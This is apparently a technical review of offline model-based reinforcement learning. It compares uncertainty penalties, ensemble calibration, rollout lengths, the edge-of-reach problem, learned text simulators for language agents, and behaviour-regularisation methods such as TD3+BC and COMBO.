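A hard stop like MOReL's depends on an estimate that identifies the worst errors, which an estimate can fail to do even if it ranks all errors fairly well. Lu and colleagues tested how well the estimates detect error spikes. When a step from the worst 1 per cent was paired with an ordinary step, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the bad step 93 per cent of the time. But bad steps are rare, so most of the steps it flagged were ordinary. Its average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are bad, averaged over possible thresholds, was 0.25. For the worst 10 per cent of steps, it was 0.55.

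The estimates were worse at detecting distance from the logged data than at detecting large errors. The same pairwise comparison was right 79 per cent of the time for the most distant 10 per cent of steps, against 90 per cent for the largest errors. This may not be a flaw, since a simulator can be accurate some way outside its data, and a policy gains from using it there. Methods that keep a policy close to logged behaviour differ from uncertainty penalties because they discourage unfamiliar actions even when the simulator predicts their results correctly.

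### Penalty weight, ensemble size and rollout length

The best penalty weight λ depends on which uncertainty estimate it multiplies and on how many networks the ensemble has. The largest predicted variance and the largest pairwise difference tend to grow with ensemble size, because more networks produce more extreme values, so a λ that suits five networks may be too large for fifteen. The ensemble standard deviation changes much less. Lu and colleagues found that no number of networks was best in general. Adding more made the estimates match true error better in some settings and worse in others.

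They then ran an automatic search over the type of estimate, λ, the number of networks (up to 15) and the rollout length (up to 50 steps), separately for each of the twelve D4RL movement datasets. The average score rose to 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with its original settings. The search chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance for nine datasets, MOPO's default for three, and the largest pairwise difference for none. The chosen ensembles had 6 to 13 networks, and the rollouts lasted 5 to 47 steps.

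The biggest gain came on the hopper's medium-expert data, which had been MOPO's worst case in 2020. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with λ at 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, whereas Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5 for both λ and rollout length. Lu and colleagues explain that long rollouts work because error tends to come in spikes, after which the simulated body often returns to a plausible state. A heavy penalty on the spikes can therefore leave the rest of the rollout usable.

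Lu and colleagues chose settings using results from the real environment, as in the original MOPO tests. They also tried one setting for all twelve datasets, with ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and a λ that adjusts itself during training, which averaged 49.0. About half of the gain over MOPO therefore came from changes shared by all the datasets, and the other half from tuning the settings for each dataset separately.

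Tuning had less effect on two tasks with a simulated robot hand, turning a pen and hammering a nail. CQL, which uses no learned simulator, beat the tuned method on five of the six datasets. Reward is rare in these tasks, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned simulator did not predict it accurately.

### Getting the scale right

A smaller λ corrects an uncertainty estimate that is too high by the same factor everywhere, but no single λ can correct one that is too high in some states and too low in others. Checking calibration tests the scale of the estimates. A model is calibrated if the true value falls below its 10th percentile 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.

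Benechehab and colleagues compared the calibration of an ensemble with that of single models on the hopper. Their best single model was autoregressive: it predicts the next state one number at a time, using each number as an input when predicting the one after it. They measured calibration error as the largest gap between observed and ideal frequencies, so 0 is perfect. Over one step, the autoregressive model's error was between 0.06 and 0.13 on the four datasets, and the ensemble's was between 0.19 and 0.23.

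The ensemble overstated its error, and the true values fell mostly near the middle of its predicted range. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network's own variance was about right and that pooling the networks added the variance of their means. If each network correctly predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 and the means differ with a standard deviation of 0.4, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5.

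Policies trained with the autoregressive model, using its own predicted standard deviation as the penalty, also scored higher than those trained with the ensemble. They averaged 67.0 against 14.1 on the medium data and 70.6 against 29.0 on the medium-replay data, but the two tied on the random data. Over ten steps, the ensemble predicted better on the random and medium-expert data, and the autoregressive model predicted better on the medium and medium-replay data.

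This is weak evidence against ensembles. The experiment covers one simulated body, with three training runs per result, and Benechehab and colleagues kept the best policy from each run according to its real return. Their ensemble was also a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues had reported a score of 67.5 for MOPO on the hopper's medium-replay data, although the benchmark's data have changed since. The experiment does suggest that a penalty can work without an ensemble if a single model's predicted spread is well calibrated.

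*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adjusts the scale with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error bounds without assuming any particular distribution. It trains several small networks to estimate the value V of each state directly from the log, without a learned simulator, and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates disagree.

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the logged transitions.
2. For each one, compute the mismatch |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, which is the gap between the value of a state and the reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed.
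3. Sort the mismatches and find the level q that a chosen share of them, such as 90 per cent, does not exceed. With 999 transitions, q is the 900th smallest mismatch.
4. Divide the disagreement in every state by q, and value states more cautiously where the result is high.

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new transition from the same source has a mismatch of at most q with at least 90 per cent probability. The guarantee covers the mismatch, not the disagreement that UNIQ divides by q. It also covers only transitions like the logged ones, and a new policy may reach different ones. Since q is the same for every state, dividing by it doesn't change how states rank by disagreement, and networks that agree on a wrong value still agree afterwards. Upadhyay describes the step as a global rescaling that makes disagreement comparable across tasks, without a guarantee for individual states.

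On nine D4RL movement tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2. IQL, the method it extends, averaged 81.6, and EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble, averaged 92.9. Removing the calibration lowered UNIQ's average on four tasks from 59.4 to 45.2. About three quarters of that drop came from the hopper task with medium-replay data, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1.

The calibration test used a single training run, and its numbers are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the main table, UNIQ averages 101.6 on that hopper task over three runs, one of which has the same random seed as the run that scored 59.3. If the settings were the same, the other two runs would have to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the paper.

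### When every network makes the same mistake

Suppose the prediction of network i is the true value plus b plus eᵢ, where b is an error all the networks share and eᵢ is the network's own error. The difference between any two predictions is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels out. If b is 1 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the networks disagree by about 0.1 while all of them are wrong by about 1. Averaging over more networks reduces the individual errors but does not change b.

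The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, and the most obvious cause is that they share training data. Some ensembles train each network on a random resample of the log, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the records, but no resample can contain a transition that the log lacks.

Networks in an ensemble can also make the same errors because they share an architecture. The networks in a MOPO-style ensemble predict each number in the next state separately. If the state records a joint's angle as a sine and a cosine, separate predictions can produce a pair that matches no angle. Every network has this limitation, so adding more of them won't reveal it. An autoregressive model avoids it by predicting the sine first, then using it to predict the cosine.

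Networks of the same kind can also extrapolate in the same biased way. Lu and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network gives an input far from its training data nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one. If this happens across the ensemble, all the networks may make similar predictions in an unfamiliar situation.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained world models on one map of a first-person maze, then opened a door that had stayed sealed during training. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so each frame looked familiar even though the layout had changed. They measured how often an uncertainty estimate was higher for a frame from the new room than for one from the familiar maze (chance would be 50 per cent).

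With DreamerV3, a widely used world model, an ensemble of full models scored only 21 per cent, and its members usually disagreed less in the room that none of them had seen. An ensemble of small prediction networks, which takes less compute, scored 33, 33, 59 and 83 per cent when added to four world models. How well disagreement works therefore depends heavily on the world model it is used with.

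Disagreement can still be useful. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, also added small one-step networks to DreamerV3. Their method flags a simulated step if the disagreement between these networks is unusually high for that point in a rollout, and discards rollouts with too many flagged steps. In a simulated highway-driving task, their agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for plain DreamerV3, although its crashes were more severe.

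That agent also received a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagreed. Because it learned online, it kept collecting real data in those states, so the driving result does not isolate the effect of the filter.

### Measuring support in the data

Since agreement doesn't show that a prediction has support in the data, Wen and colleagues try to measure the support directly. Their method, LucidWM, gives each transition a doubt

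u = W/(W + S),

where S is the amount of evidence behind the prediction and W is a constant, usually 2. In the simplest case, S is the number of times that the log contains this action in this state. An action that occurs eight times has a doubt of 0.2, and one that never occurs has a doubt of 1, even if the state and the action are each familiar on their own. DreamerV3 in effect gives every transition a doubt of 0.01, as if it had seen each one 198 times.

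A neural network can't keep a separate count for every combination, so LucidWM computes S from the network's outputs. An extra training term pushes S towards zero, and only real transitions push it back up. S should therefore stay low where there are no data, but this depends on how the network generalises, and the proof for exact counts doesn't apply.

LucidWM then converts doubt, u, into trust, roughly 1 − u, and multiplies the trust of successive steps. If four steps have trust values 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95, the accumulated trust after each is 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43. One doubtful step lowers the weight of everything after it, which makes sense because every later state depends on that prediction.

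The policy learns from a return that relies less on the simulated future after doubtful steps and more on a learned estimate of the state's value. When LucidWM compares plans, it multiplies each reward by the accumulated trust. This is cautious only if rewards are positive, because with negative rewards it shrinks the losses and makes a doubtful plan look better.

Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM on the same four research models, all much smaller than a large language model. In the maze, its uncertainty estimate was higher for the new room than for the familiar one in 77 to 96 per cent of comparisons. They also replaced the actions in simulated rollouts with random ones, in simulated control tasks and in Crafter, a survival game. LucidWM's estimate rose by a larger factor than any other. On the cheetah task with DreamerV3, for example, it rose by a factor of 2.33, against 1.04 for the ensemble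 of small networks. These factors depend partly on how high each estimate is to begin with, so the maze results are easier to interpret.

They also tested whether trust identifies bad predictions by dropping the least trusted fifth of simulated steps. On the cheetah task, dropping steps by accumulated trust removed 32 per cent of the prediction error, compared with 19 per cent when steps were ranked by their own uncertainty alone. Much of this advantage arises because later steps are usually less accurate. On three control tasks, dropping the latest steps worked as well as using trust. Among steps at the same depth, trust still helped on all three tasks, removing up to 23 per cent of the error.

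Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a larger model, with 350 million parameters, that predicts video of simulated control tasks. It learned from 200 tasks, including locomotion, object manipulation and arcade games. They used three warning signs, none of which needs an ensemble:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model converts it to an image and back;
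- how much the prediction shifts between the successive steps of its computation;
- how much predictions vary between random seeds.

They divided each of the three signs by the amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the simulated rollout. The sequences came from tasks in the training set, not from policies trained to exploit the model, so this test is closer to Lu and colleagues' test on other policies' data than to their test on exploiting policies.

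The model's errors were concentrated where it had little data. On ten tasks it had never seen, it sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, before it had predicted any movement. The first warning sign was several times higher on these tasks before the model was retrained on them than after.

Hansen and Wang used the same sign to choose which real data to collect. With 50 new trajectories per task, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale where random play scores 0.118. Data from expert policies or human players raised it to 0.362, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score is based on only three episodes per task.

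## How long should simulated rollouts be?

MOPO's short rollouts give the simulator's errors less time to build up than MOReL's long ones. But a policy trained on short rollouts relies more on a learned estimate of the reward it would receive after they stop, and that estimate can be wrong even if the simulator is perfect. In addition, language agents usually receive a reward only at the end of a task, which a short rollout may not reach.

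### Compounding error

If a simulator gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a rollout of n steps contains no mistake is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 per cent for ten steps and 55 per cent for thirty. Engineers call this build-up *compounding error*.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
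| 98% | 90% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% |

Simulated rollouts can be less accurate than this. A simulator learns from real states, but in a rollout it has to work from its own predictions, so one mistake can lead it to a state unlike anything in its training data. Rollouts can also be more accurate, because many mistakes don't affect what happens next. If a simulated shop shows the wrong number of customer reviews for a shirt, the "buy" button still leads to the checkout.

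### How MBPO branches from real data

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, the online method that MOPO later adapted. MBPO replaces a few long simulated rollouts with many short ones that start from real states.

1. Train an ensemble of simulators on all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Let the current policy take a step in the real environment, and add the result to the real data.
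3. Pick real states at random. From each one, simulate k steps with the current policy, choosing a network from the ensemble at random for every step.
4. Update the policy on the simulated transitions, 20 to 40 times for each real step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, returning to step 1 at regular intervals.

Branching allows rollouts to be shorter than the task. In a 1,000-step task, a simulator that always starts at the beginning must run for 900 steps before the policy can practise what to do at step 900. MBPO can instead take a state from step 900 of a real episode and simulate onwards from there.

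### The bound on return

Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's real return that depends on the rollout length k. It simplifies to

real return ≥ branched return − (2r_max/(1 − γ)) × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m].

The branched return is the return the method estimates from its short rollouts, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how much the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data. ε_m is the simulator's error per step when the current policy chooses the actions.

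The ε_π term shrinks as k grows, because a longer branch gives the current policy more time to move from the old policy's states to its own. The ε_m term grows with k, because each simulated step adds error. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps removes γᵏε_π from the bracket and adds ε_m, so it improves the bound when γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 7 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 16 steps if ε_m is 0.02, and zero if ε_m is 0.1 or more. The guarantee is very loose. With r_max = 1, it guarantees only that the real return is at most 16.6 below the branched return in the 7-step case, although returns can only range from −10 to 10. It is useful for understanding the trade-off, but it is not precise enough to set k in practice.

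The bound also depends on ε_m for a policy that has not yet collected any data. Janner and colleagues first assume the worst case, which is the simulator's error on the old policy's data plus 2ε_π. That sum is always larger than γᵏε_π, so the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the simulator at all. They then measured how the error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data, which justifies short rollouts of nonzero length.

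### What MBPO achieved at different lengths

On a simulated four-legged ant, MBPO reached the same performance after 300,000 real steps as its underlying algorithm, SAC, reached after 3 million without a simulator. Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on the hopper:

- Rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best.
- One-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit.
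- The simulator was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than with shorter ones.
- Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

A single simulated step helps because it predicts the result of an action that was never tried in that state. Running SAC with the same number of updates but no simulated data sped up learning only slightly.

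Janner and colleagues found little sign that policies exploited errors in the simulator. The hopper policy's simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and across the tasks the simulator tended to underestimate real returns. However, MBPO learns online, so new real data keep correcting the simulator.

### The edge-of-reach problem

MBPO and MOPO learn the value of each action from a rule that uses another estimate. After a step from state s to state s′, the value of the action in s moves towards

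reward + γ × (estimated value of s′).

The rule uses the estimate for s′ but updates only the estimate for s. If a state occurs only as the last state of rollouts, the policy never acts from it, so nothing corrects its estimated value.

Suppose the logged data cover positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the policy can move one position per step, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout can reach position 4 only on its second and final step. If the value network estimates that position 4 is worth 50 when it is really worth 0, then with γ = 0.9, moving there from position 3 appears to be worth 45, and position 2 appears to be worth about 40. The policy therefore learns to move towards position 4. Neural networks also tend to raise their estimates for neighbouring states together, so raising the estimates for positions 2 and 3 can raise the estimate for position 4 further, and the error can keep growing.

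Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such states edge-of-reach. As a test, they replaced the learned simulator with the true physics engine and left the rest of the method unchanged. With no errors to estimate, every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. Scores should have risen if simulator error were the only problem, but they did not.

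The table gives average scores over three D4RL datasets for each body. MOBILE is a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Body | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true physics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

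With perfect physics, MOBILE lost more than two thirds of its score on the hopper and over 90 per cent on the walker. The value estimates grew so large that they would have required rewards of about 100 million per step, while the simulated rewards stayed below 10.

In a second experiment, Sims and colleagues used a flat plane where the state is a position and each action is a movement. Rollouts lasted 10 steps in a 30-step task. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the policy began to move toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. The policy learned the task when the researchers inserted the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

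RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for s′. These estimates tend to differ for states whose values the networks have never trained on, so the lowest is usually much lower than the average. RAVL therefore applies pessimism to value estimates rather than to the simulator's predictions, as MOPO does.

Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked mainly by accident, because simulator uncertainty tends to be high far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. That is plausible for D4RL, where learned simulators are already highly accurate, but they note that other environments may have both simulator error and edge-of-reach states, and need a remedy for each. The experiment also used truncated rollouts, so it is weaker evidence about MOReL's much longer ones.

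### Longer rollouts with a cut-off

A longer rollout relies less on the value estimate at its end, because that estimate is weighted by γᴴ after H simulated steps. If γ is 0.99 and the estimate is 100 too high, the error adds 95 to the estimated return after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 8 after 256 steps.

This is why NEUBAY, which has no penalty to hold value estimates down, needs long rollouts. Ni and colleagues ended a rollout when ensemble disagreement passed a cut-off. With the cut-off at the highest disagreement in the logged data, many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps, and NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on D4RL's twelve movement datasets. With the cut-off at the 90th percentile, rollouts were shorter, value estimates rose far above actual performance, and the average fell to 22.5.

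MBPO did worse with 200-step rollouts, but it ran every rollout for the same number of steps, even those that had already gone wrong. NEUBAY also used 100 networks instead of a handful and normalised the values inside each network, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. Without this normalisation, predictions diverged after about ten steps in the test that Ni and colleagues show.

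Other methods also vary the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO so that the length depends on where the simulator seems reliable. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the length while training the simulator. In a test on a recording of a four-legged robot, the resulting simulator's joint angles were off by about 0.08 radians after 160 steps, while a baseline with a fixed length had collapsed by step 96.

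NEUBAY did badly on tasks where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best other method that uses a learned simulator. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which the ant gets only at the goal. Language agents usually get the same kind of reward.

### When the reward comes only at the end

Suppose an agent needs twelve steps to buy a particular lamp, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the right lamp is in the final order. A three-step branch from step 4 ends at step 7 with a reward of 0, whether or not the agent has found the lamp. Unless something estimates the value of the last state, the policy can't learn anything from the branch. Simulating to the end would produce a reward, but it would also give the simulator's errors more steps to compound.

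Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in robotics in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*. Inside a learned simulator, they train a small policy to correct the actions of a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A separate network, trained on the final moments of successful demonstrations, classifies simulated states as successful or not. They first branch rollouts from states near the end of the task, where a short rollout can reach success, and gradually move the starting points earlier.

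Tang and colleagues choose the starting points using another network, trained to estimate how far a task has progressed. They don't use this estimate as a reward, because the network learned from expert demonstrations and may be wrong about the states that a weaker policy reaches, and the policy could exploit those errors. A rough estimate is enough for choosing starting points. The success detector has a similar weakness, since it supplies a learned reward.

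On long simulated manipulation tasks, their method succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for an earlier method that also used short branches. The two methods also differ in their simulators and how they update the policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting points.

Branching is also harder for software than for a simulated robot. MBPO can start a rollout from any logged state because that state is a list of numbers that describes the robot completely. A saved page from a shop's website does not include the stock database or the site's other pages. To continue from step 4 in the real environment, someone must have saved the page, the database or the container (the isolated package of files and programs in which a terminal runs). A language-model simulator can start from text alone, but it has to guess whatever the text omits. The terminal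 simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) therefore receives a snapshot of the initial container in its instructions.

### Replaying simulated plans in the real environment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested how well long rollouts hold up in text. They used GPT-4o to generate tens of thousands of episodes in each of four environments:

- ALFWorld, which has household tasks;
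- SciWorld, which has simulated science experiments;
- TextWorld, which has text adventure games;
- WebShop, a simulated online shop.

They then fine-tuned two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response.

Seven agents attempted tasks inside the simulators. Li and colleagues replayed each agent's actions in the real environment and divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it acted there directly. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment. The table shows averages for the 7-billion-parameter simulator.

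| Environment | Exact next-step predictions | Success acting directly | Success inside simulator | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Exact-match accuracy is a poor guide to how well plans transfer. At 79 per cent accuracy per step, an 11-step WebShop rollout would match reality exactly about 8 per cent of the time, yet replayed plans kept two thirds of the direct success rate. TextWorld had the lowest accuracy but a high ratio of replayed to direct success, partly because the same situation can be described in several ways and only one counts as an exact match.

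The ratio also doesn't show whether the same tasks succeeded, because it compares overall success rates. Averages can hide large failures too. For example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every TextWorld game inside the simulator, but only 69 per cent of its plans worked when replayed.

Li and colleagues attribute the drift in WebShop mainly to search results. A simulator can learn how the shop's buttons work, but it cannot predict which products a search will return. When they started rollouts from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. As in MBPO, the simulator continued from real data, in this case the data it was least able to predict. They report this result for only one agent.

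Plans also transferred less well when an agent behaved differently from GPT-4o, because the simulators were trained on GPT-4o's episodes. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was 0.16. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reached only about 0.6 there, although Li and colleagues write that stronger agents reliably exceed 0.9. Training a SciWorld simulator on episodes from four agents, instead of the same number of episodes from GPT-4o alone, raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

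Part of the drift may arise because many text simulators predict each response from the whole conversation so far, including their own earlier predictions. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) shows that feeding predictions back can amplify errors. It also tests simulators that carry forward only a compact description of the current state, and their accuracy declined more slowly as rollouts grew longer.

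Some decisions need only one simulated step. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone, so simulating that one step is enough to predict whether the order would succeed. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks per task, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 25.6 per cent with up to 50 checks.

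### Choosing the length case by case

In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides how far to look ahead. Before each real action, it simulates K steps with a language-model simulator, reads the predicted future and then chooses what to do. Unlike in MBPO, the reward comes only from the real environment, so a wrong prediction can lead to a bad decision but not to a false reward.

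On ALFWorld, the predicted states became less accurate as K increased, while the agent's success rate peaked at K = 3 and then fell. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of letting K vary. In the simpler one, the language model reads the task and the history and outputs a number, which may be zero. The other trains the agent to choose:

1. For each step of an expert's episode, simulate futures of every length from zero up to a limit. Score each length by how likely the agent is to choose the expert's action after reading that future, minus a cost for each simulated step.
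2. Train the agent to imitate the expert and to predict the length with the best score.
3. Continue training in the real environment, with a small deduction from the reward for each simulated step.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the expert's action are −2.0, −1.5, −1.2 and −1.15 for lengths 0 to 3, and each simulated step lowers the score by 0.2. The scores are then −2.0, −1.7, −1.6 and −1.75, so the label for this step is 2, the length with the highest score. The simulated futures in step 1 follow the expert's own actions, so they may reveal part of the answer and make looking ahead seem more useful than it is. Training in the real environment can correct this.

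Liu and colleagues set the limit on K according to the usual length of a task:

| Environment | Average task length | Limit on K |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8 steps | 5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15 steps | 8 |
| WebShop | 11 steps | 7 |
| StableToolBench (tool use) | 4 steps | 3 |

The trained agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, completed 88.6 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.4 per cent without the final stage of training. Liu and colleagues also tested agents that used similar computing power to compare or revise possible actions without a simulator, and the best of these completed 78.1 per cent. The test had only 140 tasks, so the trained agent's lead over that agent was about 15 tasks. Varying the rollout length K also gave higher success than any fixed length, with less computation than long fixed rollouts. Even so, a typical decision took 14 seconds, more than half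 of it spent on simulation.

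## Is it better to stay close to logged behaviour than to penalise uncertainty?

Behaviour regularisation penalises a policy for acting differently from the policy that recorded the log, whereas uncertainty penalties and short rollouts limit how far it relies on the learned simulator. In simulated control, staying close to the log tends to work better when the log contains skilled behaviour, and relying on a simulator tends to work better when the log is poor but varied. The usual ways of training language agents already include a form of behaviour regularisation, which requires little extra work but keeps the agent close to what the logs contain.

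### Penalising distance from the log

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, expressed many earlier methods as one objective. In each logged state s, the policy π maximises

average of Q(s,a) − α × D(π, π_b),

where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a, π_b is the distribution of actions in the log, D measures how much the two distributions differ, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s) over the actions that π chooses. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as π favours actions that are rare in the log.

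With the KL divergence, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/α). Suppose the log contains action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, and their estimated values are 5 and 6. The policy picks B 23 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 94 per cent of the time with α = 0.2. An action that never appears in the log gets zero probability, however high its estimated value.

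In practice, π_b is unknown, so Wu and colleagues approximate it with a network trained to imitate the logged actions. This network gives unseen actions a small probability, so the policy may choose them if α is low. Simple versions of the objective did as well as complicated ones in tests on four simulated robots. For example, a fixed α did slightly better than one adjusted automatically during training.

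Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one extra term. They started from TD3, an online algorithm that trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. Their version, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average over the log of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the action recorded in state s. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy logged actions. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance between the two terms does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

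TD3+BC needs no simulator or uncertainty estimate. Its average score over fifteen D4RL datasets was 65.3, level with the 65.0 of Fisher-BRC, a more complex method that also penalises divergence from the log. A policy trained only to copy the log averaged 39.7. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, compared with 2 hours 12 minutes for Fisher-BRC and 4 hours 11 minutes for CQL. Changing its weighting constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, although scores on some tasks began to fall at 1 and 4. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and adds newer design choices to it.

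The squared term treats good and bad logged actions alike, so a log of mediocre actions pulls the policy towards them. It can also favour an action that nobody took. If half the logged drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the penalty is smallest when the policy drives straight into it.

Behaviour regularisation also works inside a learned simulator. BREMEN trains an ensemble of simulators, starts with a copy of the logged policy, and limits how far each update can change the policy. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MOOSE, which trains a network to reconstruct logged actions and penalises the policy for actions that the network reconstructs badly.

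### A small example with two logs

Suppose a robot pushes a puck across a table with a force between 0 and 10. Each unit of force moves the puck 10 cm, and the table ends at 75 cm. The reward is the distance the puck travels in centimetres, or zero if it falls off.

One log comes from an expert who always used a force between 6.8 and 7.2, and the other from random pushes with forces spread evenly from 0 to 10. The expert log contains only pushes that kept the puck on the table, so a simulator trained on it may predict that a force of 10 moves the puck 100 cm. A simulator trained on the random log learns where the table ends.

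The table below shows each method's real result. Behaviour regularisation here maximises λ × (predicted distance) minus the average squared difference from the logged forces, so it chooses the average logged force plus 5λ.

| Method | Expert log | Random log |
|---|---|---|
| Average push in the log | 70 cm | 28 cm |
| Behaviour regularisation, λ = 0.05 | 72.5 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Behaviour regularisation, λ = 0.4 | 0 (falls off) | 70 cm |
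| Uncertainty penalty, estimate stays low outside the data | 0 (falls off) | about 75 cm |
| Uncertainty penalty, estimate rises outside the data | about 72 cm | about 75 cm |

On the expert log, a simulator can improve the push by only a few centimetres, and trusting it too far loses everything. Ensemble disagreement may not reveal this risk, because every network can extend the same straight line beyond the data. On the random log, the simulator was trained on every force, so there is little reason to stay near the average push. No single λ suits both logs, just as no single penalty weight suited all of MOPO's datasets.

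An uncertainty penalty can also help when the best action is missing from the log but the simulator predicts its outcome correctly. In the MOPO paper, Yu and colleagues describe this as an advantage over methods that keep the policy close to logged behaviour. For example, their simulated half-cheetah learned to jump from a log of running.

### COMBO lowers the value of simulated actions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, published in February 2021, keep the learned simulator but drop the uncertainty estimate. They adapt CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log. COMBO trains a simulator on the log and runs short rollouts from logged states. It then trains the value estimate on real and simulated transitions together, with an additional term:

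β × (average Q over simulated state-action pairs − average Q over logged pairs).

Because training minimises this term, it pushes the values of simulated pairs down and those of logged pairs up. If the program could store a separate value for every pair, each update would subtract

β × (ρ − d)/m,

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in simulated rollouts, d is how often it occurs in the log, and m is how often it occurs in the mixture used for training. Suppose that mixture is half logged and half simulated. A pair that makes up 10 per cent of the simulated steps and none of the log has m = 0.05, so it loses 2β. If a pair makes up 10 per cent of the simulated steps and 20 per cent of the log, m is 0.15 and its value rises by 0.67β.

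The size of the adjustment depends on how often a state-action pair occurs, not on whether the simulator predicts its outcome correctly. In this respect COMBO resembles behaviour regularisation. Unlike TD3+BC, it also trains on states that appear only in the simulator, so the policy can learn what to do there. If β is large enough, the policy's estimated value, averaged over starting states, is no higher than its true value, though the estimate for an individual state may still be too high.

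COMBO did particularly well on tasks that differed from the logged behaviour, such as closing a door when the log came from robot arms trained to open it.

| Task | Average logged episode | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah jumping | −1,023 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Ant at a 30-degree angle | 867 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm closing a door | 5% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

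CQL, the only one of the four methods without a simulator, did worst on all three tasks.

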